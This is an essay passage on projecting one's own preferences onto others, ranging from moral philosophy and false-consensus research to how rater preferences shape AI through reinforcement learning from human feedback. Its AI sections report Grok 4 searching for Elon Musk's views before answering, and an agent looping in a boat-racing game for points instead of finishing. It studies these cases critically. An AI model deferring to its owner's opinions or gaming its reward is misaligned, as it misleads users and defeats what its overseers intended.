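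Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, was less worried about circularity. He argued that we can use moral premises to justify a moral principle, as long as we don't assume the principle itself. For example, we may argue for a duty to provide medicine from the idea that people should treat one another in ways they can justify to one another.

### Tastes that cost other people money

In his 1981 article *What Is Equality?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a society that tries to make everyone equally satisfied with their lives. Once it has succeeded, a man called Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for rare claret and plovers' eggs. Unless he gets more money, he will be less satisfied than everyone else, so the society has to take money from the others to pay for his claret.

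Dworkin thought this was plainly unfair. Louis may spend his own fair share on claret, but he can't enlarge his share by changing what he likes. Dworkin was more sympathetic to Jude, who used to want very little and so received very little. After reading Hemingway, Jude wants to see bullfights in Spain. His new taste is expensive too, but even if he were given the fare, he would have less money than anyone else. The comparison suggests that Louis's mistake is asking for more than a fair share, whether or not he set out to change his tastes.

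To work out what a fair share is, Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who divide up an uninhabited island by auction. Each starts with the same number of clamshells and bids for whatever she wants. The auction succeeds if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of goods than her own, a condition Dworkin called the envy test. Bo could bid for stone and Di for a hall. Neither would have to prove that what they wanted was important, but each would have to pay more for things that other people also wanted.

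The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place, and that egalitarians should separate what people choose from what happens to them by luck. Someone who couldn't help acquiring an expensive taste might then deserve compensation. Matthew Clayton, reviewing Dworkin's later book *Sovereign Virtue*, calls this critique powerful and says it had gone largely unanswered until then. Scanlon argued instead that Louis gets nothing because his taste is peripheral or idiosyncratic. His choice matters only because it shows that he might not have had the taste.

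These explanations lead to different treatment of Bo and Cy. Suppose Bo got his faith from his parents and can't give it up. On Cohen's view, he has a better case for help with his chapel than Louis has for help with his claret. On Scanlon's view, how he got his faith makes little difference. If Cy breaks his leg on a climb he chose to make, Cohen's distinction seems to count against him, while on Scanlon's view he urgently needs a doctor like anyone else with a broken leg. Rescuers don't usually ask whether the injured person was being sensible, which fits Scanlon's view, though choice may be more relevant to who pays for the rescue.

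Dworkin made an exception for cravings, tastes that people wish they didn't have. He thought people might deserve compensation for these, as they might for a disability. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could therefore ask for help, but Bo could not, because he embraces his faith. The more wholeheartedly he embraces it, the weaker his case becomes. This seems harsh, but Dworkin could reply that to claim compensation, Bo would have to describe his faith as a misfortune, which he would never do.

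### Why a headache differs from a mountain

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel approached the problem by asking who has a reason to act. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) quotes his definitions. A reason is agent-neutral if we can state it in a general form without essentially referring to the person who has it. For example, if something would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world, that is a reason for anyone to want it. A reason is agent-relative if its general form does refer to that person, as when each parent has a reason to look after their own child.

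Nagel thought that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. He imagined a hospital patient with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks why the pain of the man groaning in the next bed should give him any reason to want that man to have one. Nagel called the question crazy, because the other man's pain is just as awful, and its awfulness is the reason to want it relieved.

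Unlike a headache, a wish to climb Kilimanjaro gives other people very little reason to care, even though the climber's reason to try to reach the top may be stronger than his reason to get rid of a headache. Nagel called reasons like the climber's "reasons of autonomy", which come from a person's own desires, projects, commitments and ties.

Nagel's rough explanation was that we adopt ambitions but simply find ourselves wanting pain to stop. An outsider can understand why the summit matters to the climber without caring about it herself. She can see that his headache is bad without sharing his values. She has some reason to want him to succeed, because failure would make him unhappy, but his own reason is much stronger and isn't about avoiding unhappiness.

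The distinction between adopted and involuntary wants doesn't quite match the one between particular and shared wants. Scanlon observes that someone can aim to be a good son without having decided to. If Di's oldest friend died, her grief would be as involuntary as the pain of a burn, but she would feel it only because of that friendship. Nagel could say that everyone has a reason to want her grief to ease. But a drug might ease it, and it would be strange if easing her grief were all that mattered to anyone else about the loss.

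Nagel thought that anyone can recognise the value of having the freedom and general means to lead one's own life, as they can with health or food. So other people have a reason to care whether the climber can pursue his ambitions, even if they have little reason to care whether he climbs this mountain.

It remains unclear how to weigh the two kinds of reason when they conflict. The philosopher David Heyd claimed that reasons to promote human welfare are morally superior to reasons of autonomy, but that we can't compare their strength. Kagan (1982) thought Heyd's arguments were poorly worked out. If we could never compare the strength of these reasons, we couldn't say that Ada has more reason to pull a drowning child out of the harbour than to go on enjoying the quiet. More plausibly, some comparisons are easy and others have no exact answer.

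### What people live for

Bernard Williams gave particular commitments a much larger place. In his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, he distinguished desires that depend on our being alive from desires that don't. A man may want dinner this evening only because he expects to be alive and hungry. That desire gives him no reason to stay alive. But a woman who wants to finish a symphony, or to see her daughter grow up, has a reason to stay alive. Williams called desires like hers categorical.

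He took his title from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir that has kept her 42 for three hundred years. She is healthy and has all the time she could want, but everything has come to bore her. She finally refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams used the term "ground project" for a project or set of projects that gives a person's life much of its meaning. It needn't be selfish, and may be devoted to a cause or a family. Williams thought it could be unreasonable to expect someone to give up a ground project for the impartial good, since the project may be what gives them any interest in being in the world.

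A system that kept Bo fed, healthy and free but treated his chapel as optional might therefore leave him with nothing to live for.

This doesn't refute Scanlon. In his example a man asks for help with a new monument, whereas Williams was concerned with people who have to give up what they already live for. Even if the islanders don't owe Bo any slates, they may wrong him terribly by pulling down his chapel. If the system ranked both cases by how urgently people need chapels, it would miss the difference between refusing him slates and destroying his chapel.

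Williams's argument also has limits. If a man lives only for revenge, that gives his enemy no reason to let him take it. And people who lose a ground project often find another. A widow who sees no point in anything may come to love her grandchildren or her garden, but only if she stays alive and free for long enough. So health and freedom are valuable even to someone who has nothing to live for at the moment.

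### Bo's slates and Cy's ropes

Suppose that only Bo is ill this month. The system offers to bring him antibiotics, and he asks for slates instead. If the system chose him because he was ill, that isn't a reason to send him slates, even though they take up the same space. The system should offer the space on the boat to whoever has the next most urgent need. But if each resident has an equal share of the boat, as Dworkin's view suggests, Bo can fill his share with whatever he likes.

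The decision is harder if Bo gets his slates and then becomes dangerously ill. If the system treats him from the common supply, he gets both slates and medicine, and the others have less. If it refuses, it lets him die because of his devotion. The least bad option is probably to treat him and reduce his share of later, less urgent cargo to compensate the others. That is fairer to them than giving him both with no reduction, and it doesn't make medical care depend on whether the system approves of his faith.

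Cy's project competes with his own survival. Suppose each climb has a one in a thousand chance of killing him, and he climbs fifty times a year. His chance of dying on a climb is then about 5% in a year and about 63% over twenty years. If the system assessed each climb separately, it might rate every one as reasonably safe while also predicting that he will probably die climbing.

Scanlon's idea of urgency doesn't settle whether Cy should climb, because it concerns what he can claim from other people. Williams's idea helps more, because if climbing is what makes Cy want to be alive, a ban might leave him with a long life that he doesn't much want. But death would end his climbing too, along with anything he might have come to love later. These considerations don't obviously favour stopping him, but they do favour making sure he knows the risk over twenty years of climbing as well as the risk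 on a single morning.

Once Cy falls, his pain gives everyone a reason to help. If we apply Nagel's distinction mechanically, we get the odd result that the others owe Cy an expensive rescue but not a cheap rope. A sensible system would buy him the rope whether or not climbing is important, because he is going to climb anyway and a rope would make him less likely to fall.

### Letting shared interests settle what people owe

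One way to combine these views is to let shared interests determine what people owe one another, and let people's own aims determine how they use what they receive. The others owe Bo food, medicine, freedom of worship and a fair share of the boat, but he decides whether to use that share for slates.

Scanlon's later lecture provides an argument for this. He thinks that how well a person's life goes depends largely on whether she succeeds in her main aims, provided they are worth pursuing. People choosing principles for everyone don't know what those aims will be. They could choose to promote each person's well-being, whatever it turns out to involve, or they could guarantee particular kinds of opportunity, help and protection that everyone has reason to want, as Rawls does with his primary goods. Scanlon thinks the choice between these is itself a moral one, because a person's well-being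 depends on which aims she adopts, and she is plausibly responsible for adopting them.

Ada's system has a lot of information about what each resident wants, so the case for the second option has to rest on responsibility rather than ignorance. If the system paid for whatever each person needed to be happy, people with modest aims would end up paying for people like Louis.

Dividing the question this way also lets different people decide by different standards. Sen and Williams, in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), object to simply assuming that a rational person must test all her decisions by a single criterion. Bo can decide how to spend the morning based on his vow, while the system decides what to put on the boat based on who needs it most. Nagel suggested that good institutions could take on much of the responsibility for meeting general needs, which would protect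 people's private lives from unlimited demands.

The chapel shows why the arrangement needs a separate protection for projects that people already have. The arrangement also works better between strangers than between friends. Scanlon considers someone who has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, even though the career may leave her worse off. He thinks her friends may still have reason to help her, since good friends care about more than her health and income.

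### Children, severe disability and projects that need other people

A baby has no particular aims, so nobody can give it general means and leave it to decide what to do with them. Someone has to choose which language to speak to it and which songs and stories to teach it. Scanlon treats parents as a special case because they have reason to want their children's lives to go as well as possible in every respect, while most people's duties to others are more limited. That exception doesn't settle how to raise an orphan. If the system had to bring one up on the island, it would have to decide whether she spent her afternoons with Di's drums or in Ada's quiet garden. It could rule out any upbringing that left her unable to choose anything else, but many would remain, and it would still have to pick one.

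One difficulty with severe disability is cost. As Robeyns notes in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, Dworkin counted a person's physical and mental powers as part of her share of resources, along with external goods. But perhaps no amount of money can make up for a very severe disability, and a rule that always put shared interests first could use up everything the island had. Dworkin proposed asking how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability. This would limit how much help each person gets, but someone who needs more may reasonably ask why insurance that nobody bought should set that limit.

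The other difficulty is that some people can't use general means to pursue aims of their own. Imagine a man with a profound intellectual disability who can't compare ways of life, but who is calm and happy when one particular carer sings to him. He needs the song and the carer, and gets very little from freedom of conscience or a range of careers. The people responsible for him can find this out only by getting to know him, and they owe him something more particular than anything on a list of what everyone needs.

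Some projects fail even when everyone has all the means they want. Bo's choir needs four voices. If two singers leave, more slates won't replace them, and the singers have their own lives. Recordings wouldn't help if Bo wants to pray with other people.

Korsgaard, replying to Nagel, argues that values are intersubjective, rather than agent-relative or agent-neutral, and that they depend on the structure of personal relations. This fits the choir well. People who have sung together for ten years may owe one another some warning before they leave, and perhaps one last Easter. A stranger with a good tenor voice owes Bo neither. The difference depends on what these particular people have done together, so we couldn't work it out from a list of interests they all share.

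The system can help by looking for singers on the mainland, finding a time when they are all free, and sending the boat for them. It can't oblige anyone to sing, so Bo has to ask them, just as Ada has to ask for quiet.

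## Mistaking one's own preferences for everyone's

Ada may not see why she should have to ask. She might think the others would come to love a silent island, or that silence is good for people whether or not they love it. Either way, she would be projecting, or using her own preferences as a guide to what other people want or should have. Projection needn't be selfish. Ada could have the system take away Di's drums because she sincerely wants the best for Di.

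A common way to correct unfairness is to universalize, or apply the same rule to oneself as to everyone else. This works well against a man who expects others to queue but pushes in himself. It doesn't help with Ada, because she would gladly live under a rule of silence herself.

### Hare's fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare worked out in detail how universalizing is supposed to change people's minds. He held that anyone who says "I ought to do this" is prescribing the same act for every similar case, including cases in which it would be done to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* sets out his example from *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison their debtors. B may simply decide to imprison A. But if B says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C should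 imprison him, and he probably doesn't want that. The argument still applies if B has no debts, because his principle covers the imaginary case in which he does.

The argument works only if B cares more about staying out of prison than about punishing debtors. Hare realised that some people have other priorities. He used the word "fanatic" for someone so committed to an ideal that he accepts it even where it ruins him. His best-known example is a Nazi who would sincerely want to die if he turned out to be Jewish.

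Ada is much less dangerous, but she may be able to answer the same way. Suppose Bo asks her to imagine loving drums as much as Di does. She might realise how much she would hate the silence, and drop her plan. Or she might say that drumming coarsens people, and that if she loved it she would want someone to take her drums away too. This answer is consistent and makes no exception for Ada. So universalizing can correct her if her preference for silence is only a taste, but not if it is an ideal.

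Hare later tried to close this gap in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that to suppose I am someone else is to give that person's preferences the weight I would give them if they were mine. An ideal then counts as one more preference, weighted by how strongly people hold it and how many do. If I let my ideal override other people's stronger desires, I am being a kind of egoist.

Hare's later theory protects people from one fanatic much better than from many. Suppose Ada's preference for silence has a strength of 5, while the preferences against it have strengths of 3 for Bo, 1 for Cy and 9 for Di. Under the theory, silence loses by 13 to 5. But if three more people with Ada's ideal and equally strong preferences moved to the island, the total in favour would rise to 20, and Di would lose her drums.

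The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts that the logic of "I" and "ought" can support so much. I might imagine being Napoleon, and know how badly he wanted to win at Waterloo, without wanting him to win even in the imagined case. It is also unclear which preferences Hare should count. If he includes preferences about how one's neighbours live, he includes Ada's preference about Di's drumming. Excluding such preferences would protect Di, but that would be a moral decision, and Hare had hoped to derive his theory from the meaning of moral words.

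### What the golden rule tells Ada to do

The golden rule is to treat others as you would want them to treat you. George Bernard Shaw advised against this in 1903, since "their tastes may not be the same." Whether his objection succeeds depends on how we describe what a person wants from others.

Ada wants others to give her silence. If she describes her preference this way, following the golden rule means giving everyone silence, and Di loses her drums. But Ada also wants others to let her choose her own surroundings. If she describes it that way, following the rule means letting Di choose hers. Both descriptions are true of Ada, and the golden rule doesn't specify which one to use.

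Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones. A principle is universal if it mentions no particular individual, and general if it covers a wide class of people or acts. "Everyone should live in silence" and "everyone should choose their own surroundings" are both universal, so both pass a test that checks only for universality.

The more general description leaves room for other people's tastes, so we might tell Ada to use it. But she can make it more general still. She wants others to do what is good for her, so under the rule she should do what is good for Di. If Ada thinks that silence is good for everyone, she will end up with the silent island again.

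A better approach is to ask why Ada wants silence. If she wants it because she loves it, then she values being given silence because it suits her, and the corresponding act is to give Di something that suits Di. Ada can check this by asking whether she would still want silence if she didn't love it. This is Hare's test again, so it fails if silence is her ideal.

The rule "Let others choose their surroundings" could also be a projection, since it appeals to people who like choosing. Bo might prefer to let the head of his order decide where he lives and what he hears. He can hand over that decision under a rule of choice, whereas Di can't drum under a rule of silence. That is a good reason to prefer the rule of choice, but it doesn't make the rule neutral. The islanders also share their surroundings, so somebody still has to decide what happens when their choices conflict.

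### Habermas's test

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought nobody should try to settle such questions alone. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he proposed that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept its likely consequences for each person's interests, and would prefer those consequences to those of the known alternatives. Interests that people can share in this way are called generalizable.

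Habermas insisted that the people affected must actually hold the discussion. Someone who applies Kant's test or imagines Rawls's original position alone has to rely on her own understanding of everyone else's interests. If Ada misunderstands Di's interests, her conclusion will contain the same misunderstanding, however fairly she reasons.

In a real discussion, Ada proposes complete silence. Di refuses, and so does Cy, who wants the rescue helicopter to come when he falls. Ada replies that she needs silence. Habermas thought that people describe their needs in terms they learn from their culture, and that others may question these descriptions, so Di can ask whether Ada needs silence or sleep. If Ada admits that it is mostly sleep, she might propose quiet from ten at night until seven in the morning, and everyone might accept. By talking, they would have found a description of Ada's interest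 that the others can share, which she couldn't have found by using the golden rule.

The test has its own problems. If Ada refuses to allow any drumming and Di refuses any limit on it, no norm passes, and whoever has more power gets her way. Habermas allowed people to bargain over interests they can't generalize, but only if they have roughly equal power, and Ada has more than Di because she controls the system. Di might also agree to the quiet hours only because she is afraid of losing her drums. And babies, seabirds and people not yet born can't take part in the discussion.

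If Ada's system predicted what the residents would agree to, one party's guess about the others would replace their discussion, which is what Habermas was trying to avoid. The guess would save them a long evening, though, and it might be useful if it were accurate.

### How people estimate what others would do

People's guesses about what others will choose depend noticeably on their own choices. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Anyone could refuse and still get course credit. Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. The students then estimated how many of their peers would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who had refused estimated 33%. The difference was larger for the "Repent" sign, which half of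 those asked agreed to wear. Those who agreed estimated 64%, and those who refused estimated 23%.

In an earlier part of the research, 320 students each read one of four imaginary stories, such as one in which a supermarket asks a shopper for permission to use his filmed comments in an advertisement. Students who would have agreed thought that 76% of their peers would too, while those who would have refused thought that 57% would agree. Another 80 students described themselves on 34 usable questions and estimated how other students would answer. On 32 of these questions, students who placed themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did. Students who liked brown bread thought that 53% of students did too, while those who preferred white bread thought that only 37% liked brown. The differences were small for everyday activities such as watching television and playing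 tennis.

These results support only the claim that Bo would guess that more people take a vow of obedience than Cy would. They don't show that everyone thinks they are in the majority, and Bo surely knows that most people don't take such a vow.

Ross and colleagues also found that people see choices unlike their own as more revealing of character. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about someone who wore it than about someone who refused. Similarly, Ada may think Di drums because of something odd about Di, but that she herself wants silence because silence is pleasant.

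Later studies support the general pattern. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect. It also describes a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira, in which lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites thought public opinion was closer to their own views than it was. So experience of public life doesn't seem to remove the effect.

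Ambiguous wording can also make people overestimate how many others share their preferences. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found this effect to be larger for choices that people could interpret in more ways. If Ada asks herself whether people want a peaceful home, she may picture a silent garden and assume that anyone who says yes pictures the same. Di could say yes while imagining a house where nobody argues but someone plays drums in the cellar.

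### One's own choice as evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that this way of reasoning may not be mistaken. If I know nothing else about a group I belong to, my own choice is a sample of one, and I would be foolish to ignore it.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain his argument with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue. Any number of blue chips from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Before drawing a chip, you should estimate that half are blue. If you then draw a blue one, urns with many blue chips become more likely and urns with few become less likely. An urn with 80 blue chips, for example, goes from a probability of about 0.0099 to about 0.0158. When you average over all the possible urns, your estimate of the proportion of blue chips rises to about 67%. For large populations, the general formula is

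estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of chips drawn and k is the number of those that are blue.

If we treat the sandwich board in the same way, a student who knows only her own choice should estimate that two-thirds would agree if she agreed herself, and one-third if she refused. That is a gap of about 33 percentage points. Ross and colleagues found a gap of 29 points, so its size alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly.

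Dawes's argument doesn't help Ada very much, because a single observation loses most of its influence once she has others. Suppose she wants to predict whether the next stranger to land will want silence. Judging from herself alone, she should put the chance at 67%. Once she learns that Bo, Cy and Di don't want it, she has one case in favour out of four, and the formula gives (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 33%. Even if she had been right to expect that most people shared her wish, she couldn't infer from this what she may do to the rest.

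Krueger and Clement tested whether people give their own choice less weight when they have other evidence. In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich boards and estimated how many Stanford students had agreed to wear one. They then learned that first one, then three, and finally twenty Stanford students they might happen to meet had all agreed. After all twenty, those who would have agreed themselves gave an average estimate of 67%, and those who would have refused gave 52%. With that much evidence, a participant's own choice should have changed the estimate by less than 5 points, but the two groups still differed by 15.

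In another experiment, 97 students said whether criticism hurt them terribly and estimated how many people would say the same. They also saw one other person's answer, supposedly picked at random. Statistically, that answer was as good evidence as their own. But their own answer made a difference of about 21 points to their final estimates, while the other person's made a difference of about 10. The students predicted almost exactly how much the estimate of someone with the opposite answer would differ from theirs, but they didn't correct their own estimates.

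Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help much. In a third experiment, with 122 students, Krueger and Clement explained the bias to some, showed others the true figure after each estimate, and did both for another group. None of this reduced the bias across 40 statements about personality. But the experiment also supports part of Dawes's case, because the projection that led students to overestimate agreement also made their estimates slightly accurate. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.07 with the true figures, which fell to almost zero once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers.

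In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2000) found that the bias disappeared when they paid people for accurate estimates of others' choices and showed them what some of the others had chosen. If anything, participants then gave their own choices too little weight. In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) reported that the bias came back when people had to make a small effort to retrieve the information. They concluded that the bias arises because people are bad at looking for evidence, rather than because they are attached to their own case.

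Krueger and Clement's students ignored evidence they had been given, but nobody paid them to be accurate and the scenario was imaginary. Both findings give Ada reason to distrust her first guess. Engelmann and Strobel's is more hopeful because it suggests she could do much better if someone showed her the other residents' answers and gave her a reason to be accurate.

### Predicting what a relative would want

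Families know one another far better than strangers on a campus do, and hospitals rely on this knowledge when a patient can't speak. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates, who are usually relatives, predict a patient's wishes. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in various imaginary situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The review covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.

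*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Guessing yes or no at random would be right 50% of the time. The surrogates' accuracy was 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health and 58% when it involved dementia.

A surrogate may predict a patient's choices accurately without knowing the patient well. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted choices about stroke treatment with 77% accuracy. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered yes for everyone would have been right more often than the surrogates. A standard statistical measure of agreement beyond chance was close to zero in every scenario, ranging from -0.02 to 0.18.

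Mistakes like these could come from ignorance as well as projection. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted, which suggests projection. Some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a survey in which 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

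The evidence is mixed on whether talking in advance helps families predict a patient's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues found that earlier conversations made no significant difference, and that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which predictions were much better among pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes. One conversation may not cover the situation that eventually arises, which is a reason for Ada's system to ask people again when their circumstances change, and to ask them directly while they can still answer.

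### Restricting other people's choices

These experiments mostly concern beliefs about what others want. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Sandro Ambuehl, B. Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels (2021) studied what people do when they control someone else's options. Some participants, called choice architects, decided which payments others could choose from. The payments came at different times, so an impatient person could take less money sooner.

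The architects often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead. They believed removing these options was good for the people choosing. They did so even when all the payments were in the future, so nobody was tempted by immediate money.

Ambuehl and colleagues compared two explanations for why an architect removes options from other people. He might remove an option that he wishes he could resist himself, like a smoker who hides everybody's cigarettes because he can't stop smoking. Or he might remove an option because it doesn't fit how he thinks people, including himself, should choose. The results supported the second explanation. The architects acted as if they wanted to bring other people's choices into line with their own aspirations. Their decisions in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

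Choosing between payments is very different from giving up one's drums, so we should be careful about applying this finding to Ada. But it fits the worry about Hare's fanatic better than the other experiments do. Besides misjudging what others wanted, the architects used their own ideals to decide what others could have, and universalizing wouldn't have stopped them.

### How raters' preferences enter an AI system

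Projection can also enter an AI system through the people who train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors. It chose them partly for how well they recognised sensitive requests and partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a practice task. The contractors were mostly English speakers, and English speakers wrote almost all of the instructions in the data.

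Checking agreement is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it can also screen out careful people who disagree with the researchers. The researchers' preferences then affect the result through the choice of raters as well as through the instructions. The paper acknowledged that the model's behaviour depended partly on these contractors, and suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when an answer would particularly affect that group. InstructGPT shows that a small group's judgments could shape a model, though developers have since added other methods, including written principles for the system to follow.

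Hiring more varied raters wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because developers still have to combine their answers. The usual method assumes that each answer has a single underlying score, u, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The formula assumes that the bigger the difference between two answers' scores, the more consistently people will prefer the higher-scoring one. It doesn't account for raters who reliably want different things. If Ada always prefers one answer and Di always prefers the other, the method treats their choices as if they came from one undecided person.

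In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that in such cases a reward model fitted in this way ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

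Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. First place is worth two points, second place one, and third place none.

| Answer | From the 60% who rank A, B, C | From the 40% who rank B, C, A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

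The model learns the order B, A, C. No rater holds this ranking, and 60% of them prefer A to both B and C. If the raters had never seen C, which they all rank below B, the model would have put A first.

B is a defensible choice because it is the only answer that nobody puts last. A committee might pick it, knowing it was a compromise, but developers who look only at the scores could easily think they had found what people prefer.

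Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 60% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

The method also loses information about how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth -1 to each, and is worth 10 to each of the others. The average value of including it is 0.8 × (-1) + 0.2 × 10, or 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot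 learns to leave it out.

Comparisons alone can't reliably fix this, because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover each answer's average value from such data, however much of it there is. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences could also be dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence. Hare's later theory has the same weakness.

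They propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where raters may be disagreeing. They tested this on data that combined judgments about which answers were helpful with judgments about which were harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on this data gave the unsafe answer the higher score on 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A version of the new model that scored each answer near the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. Someone still has to decide what to do about the disagreements, and scoring disputed answers cautiously would also count against the Pell Grant information.

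### Whose values models express

Other researchers test finished models with survey questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers differed from those of the groups about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Some models trained with human feedback gave left-leaning answers, and the models represented the views of widowed people and those over 65 particularly badly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch.

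More recently, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and calculated the trade-offs their answers implied. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. It is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI or most raters wanted this. If the estimate is right, training can produce preferences that don't belong to any identifiable person.

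But such results call for caution. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural values changed a great deal with the format of the questions, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its agreement on others. Survey results may therefore depend as much on how the questions are asked as on the model.

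*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines about 308,000 real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude strongly supported users' expressed values in 28% of them and strongly resisted those values in 3%. This suggests that Claude often serves the user's values, which may be what we want from a chatbot helping one person write a letter. But if Ada's system worked the same way, it would support her love of silence, and the other three would have to live with the result.

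### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had just released, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. The model could search the web and Musk's social network, X. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and requesting a one-word answer. On his first attempt, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying.

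Other people got similar results. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reported that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the response referred to Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch saw the same behaviour on several other controversial topics. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quoted the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered" from the model's visible reasoning.

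The instructions that users could see did not tell the model to do this, although the obvious suspicion was that xAI had ordered it. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Because it also had the information that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company.

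xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new version. According to The Decoder (2025), the company said that this wasn't the policy it wanted for a "truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. It later said that the searches had stopped, as the headline of The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) records.

If xAI's account is correct, Musk's opinions could shape the answers without anyone projecting their preferences onto others. This is also very different from a person deliberately using AI to seize power. The model was asked for an opinion it didn't have, so it used the views of the company's owner. Outsiders noticed quickly because Grok 4 displayed its searches. If Musk's opinions had instead influenced the model through its training data or the choice of raters, there would have been no search to see,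 and a user who asked for a one-word answer could not easily have told whose opinion it was.

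## Which values a powerful system should serve: the main proposals

xAI said that it hadn't wanted Grok 4 to follow Elon Musk's opinions. Ada's system follows her wishes by design, and this choice has more in its favour than the silent island suggests.

### Serving one person or one group

A system that serves only Ada doesn't have to compare Bo's devotion with Di's love of drumming, or resolve the circular vote about the headland. Ada is also clearly responsible for what it does. If it pulls down the chapel, Bo can blame her, just as he could if her dog bit him, whereas he might have nobody to blame if the system followed a formula for everyone's good.

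Serving one person is harder than it sounds, though. Gabriel starts with a system that does exactly what its user tells it, and recalls King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Similarly, an AI agent that researchers trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game went in circles, scoring points, and never finished the race.

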